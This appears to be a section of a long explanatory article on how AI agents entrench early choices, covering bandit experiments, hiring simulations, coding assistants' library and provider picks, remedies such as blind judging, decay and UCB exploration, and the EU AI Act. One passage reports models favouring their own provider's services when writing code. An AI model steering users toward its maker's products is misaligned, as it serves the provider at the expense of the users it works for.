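In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) tested three models from 2025 in a two-armed *bandit*, a standard task of choosing repeatedly between options with unknown chances of reward. The models explored space, choosing between Planet X and Planet Y, each of which had a 25% chance of yielding gold. Unlike a 90% success rate, a 25% rate gives an agent no reason to stay with its current option. The models saw all their earlier choices and results, and each played 200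 games of 100 rounds at each of four sampling settings.

People in a comparable task divide their choices about evenly. At the least random setting, DeepSeek chose one planet at least 80% of the time in 97% of games, Gemini 2.5 in 95% and GPT-4.1 in 90%. The models almost always visited planet X first. After finding nothing, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 switched planets only 3% of the time, and GPT-4.1 switched 9% of the time. An agent that thinks an untried planet is as likely as not to have gold would leave a planet that keeps yielding nothing, so the objection to the hiring game doesn't justify this behaviour.

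In a second version, X had a 75% chance of gold and Y had 25%. At the least random setting, all three models chose X at least 95% of the time. But X was also the planet they tended to try first, so they could succeed without exploring. A better test would have made Y the good planet in half the games.

Wang and colleagues explain the rigidity with a simple learning model. After each round, the value V of the chosen planet moves towards the result r, which is 1 for gold and 0 for nothing:

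**V ← V + A(r − V)**

The learning rate A sets how far a value moves after each outcome, and a second number, τ, sets how strictly choices follow the values. With equal planets, the best fit had low learning rates (0.09 to 0.22) and a τ of almost 5, the highest the researchers allowed. They conclude that the models learn slowly and choose almost deterministically.

But this explanation doesn't fully fit the behaviour. Even if X's value had settled at 0.25 and Y's were still zero, a τ of 5 would make the model choose Y 22% of the time, but at the least random setting, the models switched after only 3% to 9% of failures. They may have been repeating their last choice largely regardless of its result, a habit related to choice-supportive bias. Wang and colleagues suggest adding a term for repetition to the learning model. The difference matters to an evaluator because better records of late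 deliveries can help an agent that learns slowly but may not help one that repeats its choices.

Making the models' sampling more random didn't make them good explorers, because random sampling also makes an agent abandon options it has good reason to keep. At the most random setting in the second version, Gemini 2.5 left a planet after 51% of failures but also after 32% of successes, and its average winnings fell from 74 to 50. In the song experiment, making the sampling less random didn't reduce herding.

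All three models had to answer with a single letter, so they couldn't reason first. The results are therefore a warning about agents that make quick repeated choices, but may not apply to current agents that think before placing an order.

### When recruiters share their results

*Collective Bias Emerges Even from Rational Social Learning* (Gao and Bai, 2025) tests whether agents that share what they learn correct each other's unlucky starts. In its experiment, networks of ten hiring managers chose repeatedly among ten groups of candidates. The managers either learned only from their own hires or saw every manager's choices and results. Gao and Bai ran the experiment with simulated Bayesian learners that used Thompson sampling, with GPT-4o agents and with 2,000 people.

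| | Extra successful hires from sharing, when one group is best | Effect of sharing when all groups are equal |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian learners (1,000 rounds) | 2.1% | A few groups get over half of hires, and some get under 1% |
| GPT-4o agents (200 rounds) | 4.75% | One group gets about 80% of hires |
| People (50 rounds) | 17% | One group gets over half of final-round hires in 78% of trials |

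Without sharing, each of the equal groups received a similar share of hires, both from the Bayesian learners and from the GPT-4o agents. Part of this contrast comes from adding up the managers' choices. Ten separate managers can each favour one group, but if their favourites differ, the market as a whole still looks even. Sharing gives them all the same early results, so they are more likely to settle on the same group. When the groups were equal, sharing did not change the number of successful hires the Bayesian learners made.

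Nobody in these networks withheld or distorted information, and the managers saw actual results as well as choices. Sharing good data honestly is therefore not enough to prevent concentration. The researchers didn't rely on GPT-4o for the arithmetic, so they gave it summaries of what the results implied about each group. Its strong concentration is unlikely to come from miscounting, and suggests that it responded too strongly to small differences in the summaries.

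More exploration, optimistic initial beliefs and a larger number of groups all reduced the concentration but did not eliminate it. A later version of the study, *Rational Social Learning Makes Group Hiring More Efficient and Biased*, added hiring professionals and found the same pattern. It argues that the outcome depends on how clearly the options differ. A purchasing agent that pools delivery records from the many firms it serves should therefore find a clearly better supplier sooner, but if several suppliers are equally good, it may give most of the business to one of them.

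### Telling a low bar from a lack of exploration

Early choices shape later ones in all these experiments, but not all of them test whether agents judge favoured options by a lower bar. An agent can apply such a bar only if it has evidence about the option it is judging.

| Experiment | What the agent knew about the present option | What the record contained | What the result is evidence about |
|---|---|---|---|
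| Hashemi and colleagues | Title, then lyrics if it picked the song | Other agents' recommendations | Exposure and the bar combined |
| Wu and colleagues | Village only, in the main version | Its own hires and their results | Exploration |
| Wang and colleagues | Nothing but a letter | Its own choices and their results | Exploration and repetition |
| Gao and Bai | Group only | Its own results or everyone's | Exploration and the effect of sharing |

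So only the song experiment could reveal a lower bar, and its published figures don't isolate one. An agent that does badly in the other three experiments may still judge bids fairly when it has them. An agent with exactly the right bars may also never try a newcomer, because those bars don't account for the value of learning.

A purchasing test can measure both the agent's bar and its willingness to explore. To measure the bar, the evaluator shows the agent the same bid with different supplier records and no competing bids. To test exploration, the evaluator offers an established supplier and a newcomer together and varies how many orders are still to come. If this is the last order, the agent learns nothing useful from trying the newcomer. If 200 orders remain, a small trial may be worth its cost. An agent that values learning will choose the newcomer more often when many orders remain,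 while one that only compares today's bids will choose it equally often in both cases.

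## Measuring whether exposure has narrowed in use

Experiments can show what an agent tends to do, but not whether real suppliers, films or software libraries get fewer chances as a result. To find that out, an evaluator needs records of actual choices and a way to measure how widely those choices are spread.

### The measures

Suppose eight suppliers, four of them newcomers, bid for a firm's orders each quarter. In the first quarter, human buyers place 100 orders, split 30, 20, 20, 10, 10, 10, 0 and 0 among the suppliers. In the second, the agent places 100 orders, split 60, 20, 10, 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The suppliers with no orders are all newcomers.

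| Measure | Calculation | Human buyers | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 2Σixᵢ/(nΣxᵢ) − (n + 1)/n | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Entropy | −Σ p log₂ p | 2.45 bits | 1.57 bits |
| Effective number of options | 2 to the power of the entropy | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| Catalogue coverage | Share of options chosen at least once | 75% | 50% |
| Newcomer entry rate | Share of newcomers that win a first order | 50% | 0% |

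In the Gini formula, n is the number of suppliers and xᵢ is the number of orders won by the supplier with the i-th fewest orders. In the entropy formula, p is a supplier's share of orders. The effective number is easier to interpret than the entropy. It means that the agent's orders are as varied as if it had split them equally among three suppliers.

The Gini coefficient depends heavily on which options are counted. If the firm's list also contained eight dormant suppliers, the human buyers' Gini would rise from 0.43 to 0.71 with no change in orders, while the effective number would stay at 5.5. Coverage and entry rates tend to rise with the number of orders, so an evaluator should compare periods with equal numbers of orders.

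Pooled figures also don't show who chose what. Suppose two departments each placed 50 of the agent's orders. If both divided their orders in the same way, each had an effective number of 3.0. But one department might have bought only from the leading supplier while the other divided its orders 10, 20, 10 and 10. Averaging the two departments' entropies gives an effective number of 1.95 within a department. Dividing the pooled figure of 2.97 by 1.95 gives 1.53 for the difference between departments, on a scale from 1 (identical choices) to 2 (no supplier in common). An agent that gives everyone the same advice reduces the difference between users, while one that follows each user's habits reduces the variety in each user's choices.

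### Why concentration is not enough

The leading supplier's share doubled when the agent took over. The agent may have entrenched that supplier, or the supplier may have cut its prices that quarter. Concentration in software is ambiguous in the same way. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) describes outcomes in open-source software as highly concentrated, and says this is consistent with a few projects being far better than the rest.

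A firm can separate the two explanations by having the agent judge every live bid a second time with the supplier's record hidden, without acting on the result. If the leader would still win 55 of 100 orders, its bids explain most of its lead. If it would win only 30, its record accounts for the other 30 it wins now, and the evaluator can ask whether past deliveries justify that much. Nobody can rerun a whole market this way, so the next best test is to compare the market, before and after the agent arrived, with a similar one the agent didn't reach.

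Concentration can rise while an incumbent loses its lead. *What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) gave Anthropic's coding agent 2,430 requests that named no tool, such as "add user authentication". For managing the state of a web application, the agent picked the library Zustand 57 times, TanStack Query 17 times and React Context 14 times, an effective number of 2.4. Their company, Amplifying, which sells such benchmarks, later repeated the requests with a newer model in *What Fable Actually Chooses*. TanStack Query then led Zustand by 16 to 14 and React Context was never picked, so the effective number fell to 2.0. Part of that fall may have occurred because the first study tested three models and the second tested only one.

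### Agents that choose for people

Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B\*\*\*\* Effect*, measured both how far people's choices differ from others' and how varied each person's own choices are. They began with 1,000 American Facebook users. For each, they drew 50 pairs of pages the user already followed and asked GPT-4o which page in each pair to follow next. A generic agent knew nothing about the user. A personalised agent had the user's age, gender, ten other pages and a 20-line profile based on status updates. The baseline was a random pick from each pair. Because the user had chosen both pages, avoiding unwanted pages couldn't explain an agent's preference for popular ones.

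In a second experiment, 348 people each picked 10 to 15 items from catalogues of 150 films, 150 books and 150 podcasts. GPT-5-mini then picked the same number for each person, given either no information about them or a summary of their ChatGPT history. The table gives differences from the baseline in the first experiment and from people's own choices in the second. They are measured in Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation), which is unrelated to the sensitivity d'.

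| | Generic agent, Facebook | Personalised agent, Facebook | Generic agent, catalogues | Personalised agent, catalogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness (how unpopular the choices were) | −0.21 | −0.08 | −2.20 | +0.74 |
| Spread over topics | −0.21 | −0.31 | +0.29 | about 0 |
| Psychological variety | +0.12 | −0.09 | +0.29 | −0.18 |

Generic agents chose more popular options in both studies, and with the catalogues the effect was very large. Personalised agents reduced this effect on Facebook and reversed it with the catalogues, where they chose less popular items than people did. Personalisation also reduced the variety within each person's choices, but the evidence for this is weaker. The range of topics narrowed on Facebook but not with the catalogues, and psychological variety fell only slightly. The studies also measured psychological variety differently, the first by the personalities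 of a page's followers and the second by how much the items' descriptions differed.

Some people saw a catalogue that an AI had sorted, either for a general audience or for them personally. The sorting hardly changed how popular or varied their choices were, so delegating the choice to an AI mattered much more than having it sort the catalogue.

Choosing items one at a time, as a purchasing agent usually does, reduced variety for all four kinds of agent that Matz and colleagues compared. One kind saw the person's earlier choices in the same catalogue and then each of its own picks. Its spread over topics was 0.39 standard deviations below that of a random selection when it chose everything at once, and 1.72 below when it chose one by one. People were 0.36 below. But the generic agent, which saw no record of its picks, also fell from 0.10 to 1.05 below, so a growing record is not the only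 cause. An agent that can't see its earlier picks can't balance its list. Matz and colleagues conclude that choosing one at a time also made the choices more popular, but in their figures this happened with only two of the four kinds of agent.

In these experiments, agents accepted popular options more often. The experiments don't show that the agents required less evidence for those options, and the agents' choices never affected an item's popularity or a later model. Only the agent that saw its own picks had even part of a feedback loop, and it received no information about whether the person liked them.

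### What coding assistants write well

Software offers more evidence, because code is public and shows which tools its authors chose. In *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, Gu, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five models 3,011 programming problems in each of nine languages. DeepSeek-V3, the best of the five, solved 80% of the problems in Python at the first attempt, but only 24% in Erlang and 21% in Racket, two little-used languages. Success matched popularity less closely among the widely used languages. The same model did better in Go (77%) and Rust (71%) than in C (68%), although C is more popular than either.

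They also had coding tools build complete applications with different combinations of frameworks. Where tasks allowed a choice between mainstream and niche technology, the mainstream versions typically worked after one or two rounds of correction, while the niche ones often needed five to ten.

A model that picks Python because it writes Python more reliably may be judging well. With a single attempt and DeepSeek-V3's success rates, Erlang would be the better choice only if a working Erlang program were worth 3.3 times as much as a working Python one. The language test assigned the language, so it measured ability, not preference. The difference in ability it found is a good reason for a higher prior. Gu and colleagues assume the rest of the loop, in which developers move to the languages that assistants handle best and publish more code in them, which improves the next models. *Agentic Much?*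 (2026) found that the use of coding agents on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, is not especially concentrated in the most popular languages, so weaker support does not seem to have kept agents out of less popular ones.

### Whether models favour their own provider

*Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) used a control group to account for services being chosen because they are good. It gave models 20 tasks that need an outside service, such as storing files or transcribing speech, where several companies offer comparable products. Ten models came from companies linked to one of those services, and three, the control group, did not. It measured bias as the difference between how often a model chose its own provider's service and how often the control group chose it.

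| Model | Bias when writing single pieces of code | Bias when building a ten-file project as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | +18.8 points | +39.2 points |
| Nova Pro (Amazon) | +12.2 points | +30.8 points |
| GPT-5.4 Mini (OpenAI) | +7.9 points | +18.2 points |

These were the largest effects. Six of the ten linked models were significantly biased when writing single pieces of code, and listing the alternatives in the prompt did not reliably reduce the bias.

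The projects also show an early choice influencing later ones. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used a Google service in the first file, 90% of its choices in four later files with unrelated jobs were also Google's. The model may have chosen Google for the whole project at the start. To test this, Catal and colleagues gave three models a first file that already used a particular provider. The later files mostly used the same provider, and in two comparisons they did so 28 and 20 percentage points more often when that provider was the model's own.

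Some of this persistence is sensible, because a project with one provider needs fewer accounts and less upkeep. The extra persistence for a model's own provider is harder to justify that way. In the experiment, an earlier choice made the same option more likely to be chosen again within one project. Catal and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't measure whether customers later find it hard to leave.

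### Libraries in real projects

In real projects, agents use a wide range of libraries. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) examined 26,760 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) written by five coding agents, and found that the agents imported 3,988 different external libraries. In the earlier study by Twist, Harman and colleagues, models that wrote code outside a project kept to a few favourite libraries.

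That number measures coverage, not how evenly use is spread across libraries. React appeared in 36% of the TypeScript requests that imported an external library, and pytest in 42% of the Python ones. Agents also tend to use the libraries already in an existing project, so the variety partly reflects earlier choices by the developers of 1,832 projects.

Only 1.3% of the requests added a new dependency, meaning a library the project had not used before. This suggests that projects rarely adopt new libraries, but the figure is uncertain. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, counted 53,277 changes to dependency lists in a larger set of requests from the same data. About 24,000 of these (45%) were additions, compared with 2,128 in Twist and Zhang's count. Singla, Çakar and colleagues' wider coverage of languages explains some of the gap,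 but probably not all of it. Twist and Zhang found only nine TypeScript requests out of 7,480 that added a dependency, which seems very low for a language whose users rely on many small packages.

Agents may still be more conservative than people. Singla and colleagues' totals work out to an average of 1.6 dependency changes per request for agents and 9.6 for people. A few very large requests could skew those averages, and the two groups may have worked on different tasks. Both studies record which libraries agents accept, but not what happens to a library afterwards.

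### Whether the picks change later adoption

The closest evidence on that step comes from GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. Batikas (2026), in *Generative AI and Market Structure in Open-Source Software*, compared Python, which Copilot fully supported, with R, which it did not, using 1,351 packages available in both languages. The study compared the periods before and after October 2021, when the number of people with access to Copilot rose from under 5,000 to about 100,000 in a month.

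Relative to R, the packages that Python projects depended on became more concentrated. Entropy fell by 0.030, equivalent to losing about 28 of 961 effective packages, or 3%. Only the quarter of packages that already had the most dependents gained significantly, by about 0.22 new dependents a month each. Stars and forks, which let people bookmark or copy a project without relying on it, showed no such change in concentration. A test using a false start date a year earlier found no effect, and a comparison of Rust with Haskell gave a similar result to the main comparison.

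Batikas also asked models similar to Copilot to complete real import statements. They suggested packages from the top quarter more than twice as often as other packages. A package's suggestion rate predicted its gains, but its frequency in the training data did not. This is good evidence that a model's picks can change adoption, although other events in Python after 2021 may have contributed to the gains. It doesn't show that the gains were undeserved, because the most used packages may also be the best. Copilot left the final decision to a programmer, and Batikas expects a larger effect from agents that edit the dependency list themselves, but did not test this.

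Individual programmers seem to have become more adventurous over roughly the same period. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) compared the same American developers at times when they used more or less AI, up to the end of 2024. Writing 30% of their code with AI was associated with 2.2% more new libraries and 3.5% more new combinations of libraries. The market can still concentrate if developers all try the same libraries, and an evaluator who measured only variety within users would miss this. The pattern was reversed with the catalogues, where personalised agents chose less popular items than people did but slightly reduced the psychological variety of each person's choices.

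Success in open source also tended to lead to more success before AI assistants arrived. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, measured contributors' success by how many packages came to depend on their work. Lasting personal advantage explained only about a fifth of the persistence in success, and the rest behaved like temporary momentum. Allowing for the ageing of careers, the weight of the lasting advantage changed by +0.03 after ChatGPT's release. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.22 to +0.23, so the data can't rule out a sizeable change in either direction. Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?*, found no consistent rise in code similarity in 50 long-lived projects between 2021 and 2026. But they compared functions within each project, so their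 results can't show whether many projects converged on one library.

Entry rates are harder to establish. *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026) found no obvious jump in the number of new Python packages after ChatGPT's release, while the security company Socket, in *AI has taken over open source*, dates a sharp change in JavaScript packages to January 2026. Neither count is an entry rate, because a new package counts as an entrant only when somebody else uses it. If twice as many packages appear but the same number gain users, the entry rate halves. Download figures for established libraries don't measure entry either. The software company Probabl, in *Data deep dive #1*, found comparable growth in ten popular Python libraries, but none of them were new.

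The loop closes through training only if greater adoption also makes later models favour the same libraries. Amplifying's two rounds of requests show that leaders can change between models. In six of 19 categories, the newer model had a different favourite. It preferred Drizzle, a newer database tool, to the established Prisma by 13 to 1, compared with 27 to 17 in the first round. In 21% of cases, up from 11% with the oldest model tested, it wrote its own code and so used neither new nor established tools. But a change of favourite could mean either that the new leader was better or that it had become more common in the training data. A direct test would take libraries that gained users because one model suggested them, and check whether the next model suggests them more often than equally good libraries that the first model hadn't promoted.

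## Reducing entrenchment, and what it costs

A remedy for entrenchment helps only if it changes the step in the feedback loop that causes the problem. If an agent never opens a newcomer's bid, stopping it from counting deliveries twice won't help that newcomer. Getting it to open more newcomers' bids won't help either if it then refuses them all. Some remedies have almost no downside, while others require accepting bids that will probably turn out badly.

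### Counting the record once

To stop an agent from counting a supplier's record twice, a firm can have the agent judge the bid first, without the record, and then use a formula to combine that judgment with the record.

1. Software removes the supplier's name, ratings, badges and endorsements from the bid.
2. In a new conversation, the prompt tells the agent that half of all bids turn out well, and the agent gives the chance that this one will.
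3. Software converts that chance into odds. Because the agent started from even odds, these are the bid's likelihood ratio.
4. Software multiplies them by the prior odds from the delivery record and compares the result with the posterior bar.

Suppose the agent gives a bid a 60% chance, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If the bid came from the established supplier, with prior odds of 4 to 1, the final odds are 6 to 1 (86%). If it came from the newcomer, with prior odds of 1 to 4, the final odds are 0.375 to 1 (27%). The established supplier's bar stays at −0.17, whereas it fell to −1.10 when the agent counted the deliveries twice. The newcomer's bar doesn't change.

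Telling the agent to disregard the record is simpler but less reliable. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4.1 and the small Qwen2.5-7B 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, both with the person's race and gender and without them (the blind version). GPT-4.1's log-odds of "yes" differed from its blind answers by an average of 3.85 when race and gender were stated, 4.64 when it was also told to ignore them, and 9.24 when it was instead asked what it would have decided without knowing them. These instructions partly reduced the average bias between groups but made individual decisions less like blind ones.

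Showing each model the verdict of a copy of itself that had read the case without those details worked much better. Both models usually adopted that verdict, and neither then significantly favoured any group.

Two of the study's results are reasons to have software do the redacting and the combining. When GPT-4.1 was told to ignore race and gender and wrote the redacted version itself, it left in gendered pronouns a third of the time. In a second experiment, on disputes between the user and someone else, it followed the blind copy's verdict in 83% of cases when that verdict favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. Both models are old, and race and gender deserved no weight in these decisions. A supplier's delivery record deserves some weight, so a test on suppliers would also have to show that the formula in step 4 works.

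That formula needs well-calibrated probabilities, and the evaluator can check their calibration on bids of known quality. Blind judging also loses a little information, because an agent without access to past orders can't interpret "same box as last time".

### Letting an old record fade

The remedy for a stale record is decay, which gives an order less weight as it ages. With a half-life of one year, an order placed today has full weight now, half in a year and a quarter in two years.

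For the supplier with 31 good orders out of 38, all recent, we again estimate the prior with the (g + 1)/(n + 2) rule. If the firm then stops ordering for two years, the record shrinks to 7.75 good orders out of 9.5.

| Years without an order | Prior | Evidence bar | Bar after one bad delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | −0.17 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 0.76 | −0.02 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.63 |

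The bar rises slowly, but the record becomes much easier to overturn. After two years, a bad delivery raises the bar three times as much as it would have at the start. This rule lets the prior drift towards 0.5, but a firm whose newcomers turn out well only 20% of the time should let it drift towards 0.2.

Decay also limits how much weight the record of a supplier in regular use can carry. With weekly orders and a half-life of 26 weeks, a record never counts for more than about 38 orders. Suppose a supplier makes 200 good deliveries and then fails every week. Its prior takes 200 weeks to fall to one half without decay, but 26 weeks with it.

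A shorter half-life makes the estimate react faster but also makes it noisier. For a supplier that consistently delivers well 80% of the time, the estimate is typically off by about four percentage points with a half-life of 26 weeks and seven with a half-life of eight weeks. The firm can choose a half-life by checking which one would have best predicted its past deliveries. Decay requires no extra orders, but it discards some good evidence about suppliers that haven't changed.

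### Buying the missing outcomes

To learn how the bids it refuses would have turned out, a firm can accept a small random share of the bids below the bar and record each one's chance of being accepted. Blind judging and decay don't provide this information.

The number of trials depends on how large an error the firm wants to detect. Suppose the agent gives newcomers a prior of 0.2. If it is right, 13% of the newcomers it refuses are good. Call that share p₀, and let p₁ be the share if the prior is wrong. For an 80% chance of detecting the error, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the firm needs about this many trials:

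**n = [(1.64√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁)))/(p₁ − p₀)]²**

| True share of good newcomers | Share of refused newcomers that are good | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37% | 16 |
| 40% | 28% | 37 |
| 30% | 20% | 146 |
| 25% | 17% | 575 |

Suppose a firm receives 20 bids a week from newcomers and accepts 5% of those that fall below the bar. That gives it a little under one trial a week, so the 16 trials needed to detect a serious error take about five months, and the 146 needed to detect a small one take more than three years.

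If the agent's prior was right, 16 trials produce about 14 bad deliveries and two good ones, or 12 more mistakes than without the trials. If half of newcomers are in fact good, the trials add only about four mistakes. Correcting the prior then prevents about eight mistakes in every hundred newcomers' bids. At 20 bids a week, that offsets the four added mistakes in under three weeks.

The firm can spend less by giving bids just below the bar a higher chance of a trial than bids far below it. It must then divide each trial's result by the chance that bid had of being tried, as in the correction for predictive policing.

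### Making room for newcomers

If the agent never reads newcomers' bids, the firm can reserve places for them. Suppose the agent gets 20 bids a week and reads only ten, starting with the suppliers that have had the most orders, so it never reaches the ten newcomers at the bottom. Reserving two of the ten places for newcomers drawn at random gives each one a one-in-five chance of being read each week. A good newcomer, who would otherwise never get an order, then waits about 12 weeks on average for its first, if the agent can accept any bid that clears the bar and treats accepting a bad bid and rejecting a good one as equally serious mistakes.

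The firm can also lengthen the list to 12, which requires two more readings but displaces nobody. A longer list reduced herding in the song experiment but didn't eliminate it.

Reading newcomers' bids does little to help them if the firm places only one order a week and ten established suppliers compete for it, so the firm has to reserve orders for newcomers as well. With priors of 0.8 for established suppliers and 0.2 for newcomers, and a d' of 1.5, the best-looking of ten established suppliers' bids is good about 99% of the time, compared with about 64% for the best-looking of ten newcomers' bids. Reserving one order in 20 for newcomers lowers the overall share of good deliveries from 99% to about 97%. Reserved places need an end date or a regular review, since the Rooney Rule worked better in Komiyama and Noda's simulations when firms eventually dropped it.

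### A bonus for what the agent doesn't know

Random trials and reserved places treat all newcomers alike. *Upper-confidence-bound* (UCB) exploration instead favours the options the agent knows least about. At round t, an option tried n times gets this score, and the agent picks the highest:

**average result so far + √(2 ln t / n)**

At round 100, an option tried 50 times with an average of 0.8 gets a bonus of 0.43 and a score of 1.23. An option tried four times with an average of 0.5 gets a bonus of 1.52 and a score of 2.02, so the agent tries the second option. The scores can exceed 1 because they are used only to rank the options.

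If the second option keeps averaging 0.5, the agent tries it 14 more times before going back to the first. At the observed averages, those tries produce about four fewer successes than the first option would have. If the second option really succeeds 90% of the time, its average will rise and the agent will keep choosing it. A neglected option's bonus also grows slowly as t rises, so an unlucky start never excludes it permanently. The subsidy that Komiyama and Noda analysed gives firms a similar bonus in money.

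Language models don't reliably explore like this on their own. Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, had GPT-5, GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-7B pass each of 50 arithmetic questions to one of two peers, one of which was right 60% of the time and the other 50%. In most of the 30 runs, the model gave nearly all its questions to one peer, sometimes the worse one. The UCB rule usually favoured the better peer. Fifty questions are too few to tell 60% from 50% with confidence, so the early commitment is stronger evidence of poor exploration than the wrong choices.

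Prompting models to explore didn't solve the problem. In a test with hard science questions, the prompt told four models to balance trying new peers against using good ones. GPT-5 still consulted Qwen2.5-7B, a much weaker model, in 294 of 297 interactions. In another test, ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B held different passages of text, and only some had the text needed to answer a question. With the same instruction, their choices of whom to consult were worse than random. A version of the UCB rule, which Choi and colleagues ran outside the models, did better in both tests. Newer models may explore better, and most models in the hiring game varied their choices once diversity earned a bonus.

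Training on the task can make exploration worse. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that models trained on repeated choices earned more overall but gave up on the best option too early more often than the untrained model. Wang and colleagues warn that sampling more randomly, instead of adding exploration, may just produce answers in the wrong format. A firm should therefore calculate the bonus in ordinary software and use the language model only to read the bids.

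The basic rule has to try every option once before it can compare them, which is impractical when thousands of job applicants each apply once. A *contextual* version learns from characteristics that applicants share, and gives a bonus to applicants whose characteristics are rare in its data.

### Exploration in hiring

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tested a contextual version on 88,666 applications made between January 2016 and April 2019 for consulting, financial analysis and data science jobs at a large American company. Recruiters interviewed about 5% of applicants, and the company hired about 10% of those interviewed.

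The study compared the recruiters' choices with those of two algorithms. Both learned from the 2016 and 2017 interviews to predict whether an applicant would be hired if interviewed, and both updated after every 100 later applicants. The first, a standard supervised-learning model, picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The second added a UCB bonus to its predictions for applicants with unusual combinations of education, work history and demographic traits.

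| | Recruiters | Supervised learning | UCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewees hired (estimated for the algorithms) | 10% | 32% | 27% |
| Interviewees who were Black or Hispanic | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Interviewees who were women | 34% | 41% | 38% |

Because it explores, UCB yielded about five fewer hires per hundred interviews than the supervised model, but it still did far better than the recruiters. About 13% of applicants were Black or Hispanic. Their share of interviews was a third of that under the supervised model and nearly twice that under UCB.

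The hiring rates are estimates because the company never interviewed most of the people the algorithms chose. Li and colleagues dealt with these missing outcomes in three ways:

1. They looked only at applicants whom the company had interviewed. When each method picked its top half of this group, the company had hired 17% of those whom only UCB picked and 6% of those whom only a model of the recruiters picked.
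2. They estimated the missing outcomes from interviewed applicants with similar characteristics, which produced the rates in the table. This assumes that recruiters had no useful information missing from the data. That is plausible, because they saw only the online application.
3. They used the fact that the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random and that some recruiters were more lenient. Among people who got an interview only because their recruiter was lenient, the company hired 8.5% of those with high UCB scores and 6.3% of those with low ones.

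The third comparison needs the weakest assumptions, but its gap is small and could be due to chance. Most of the evidence that the algorithms chose better comes from the first two. A firm that runs several purchasing agents with different bars could use the third method without deliberate trials, provided it assigns bids to the agents at random.

Being hired is also an imperfect measure of quality, because it depends on the company's own managers and on whether the applicant accepts. Data on later performance covered only a few hundred people.

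Neither algorithm visibly learned anything during the 16-month test. The researchers could add an outcome only when the company had also interviewed the applicant, which left little data to learn from. To examine learning, they simulated a steady rise in the quality of Black applicants. UCB detected the rise much sooner than the supervised model, which rarely selected them and so rarely received data on their performance. When the researchers simulated a fall in a group's quality instead, UCB soon stopped favouring that group. The study is therefore good evidence about whom exploration selects and its initial drawbacks, but the evidence for its long-run benefit comes from theory and simulation.

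Hiding race, ethnicity and gender from UCB reduced the Black and Hispanic share to 14%, still above the recruiters' figure, and lowered the hiring rate modestly. Reserving interviews worked much worse. When the supervised model had to match the make-up of each batch of 100 applicants, its estimated hiring rate fell to about 10%. Li and colleagues attribute this to the fixed timing, which made the model pick minority applicants in weak batches and pass over good ones in strong batches. To avoid this problem, a purchasing firm that reserves orders for newcomers should set a number per quarter and let the agent choose the weeks.

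### Who bears the risk, and when to keep the bar high

Exploration often harms people other than those who benefit from it. When a trial order arrives late, the buying department gets a better estimate, but the warehouse staff don't have the boxes they needed. In lending, an applicant who gets a loan in a random trial and defaults is harmed along with the lender. Keeping the stakes small, such as by ordering a few boxes or making a small loan, limits the harm. It also helps to tell people that they are part of a trial and let them decline.

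Newcomers can also abuse the remedies, because they have no record to lose. A supplier with two good orders out of ten has a prior of 0.25 and an evidence bar of 1.48. If the firm gives newcomers an even prior, the supplier can lower its bar to 0.75 by registering under a new name. Under UCB, the new name would get a trial straight away. A low prior for newcomers removes this incentive, which is one reason not to raise it without evidence. If the firm does raise it, it can check who owns each bidder, limit trials to one per owner or ask for a deposit, though a deposit also keeps out honest suppliers with little cash.

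A strict bar for unknown options is sometimes right. Suppose one unfamiliar software package in 200 steals passwords, and a theft costs 1,000 times what a better package saves on each project. The average loss from installing an unfamiliar package is then five projects' savings. If one in 20 is better than the package in use, a trial is worthwhile only if the firm would use the better one on more than 100 projects. This calculation also assumes that a trial would reveal whether a package steals passwords, but a malicious package can appear harmless until it is widely installed, and attackers would exploit places reserved for new packages. A coding agent should therefore examine unfamiliar packages in an isolated environment that holds no passwords, and keep a strict bar for any other use.

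An agent that recommends medical treatments shouldn't pick unproven ones at random either. Clinical trials collect the missing outcome data with patients' consent and with doctors watching for harm, and the agent can learn from the results.

### The European rule on feedback loops

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act covers such loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers must remove, or at least minimise, the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and must address any such loops with appropriate measures. The article doesn't prescribe a remedy or a test.

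As of December 2026, the rule does not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed it without changing its wording. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety law. According to the National Law Review, the first group includes employment, education and credit assessment, and its original date was 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market by the new dates will have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

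A hiring agent would normally fall under the rule, but an agent that only buys packaging probably would not. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the Commission's draft guidelines also treat linked AI agents as high-risk if their combined actions serve a high-risk purpose.

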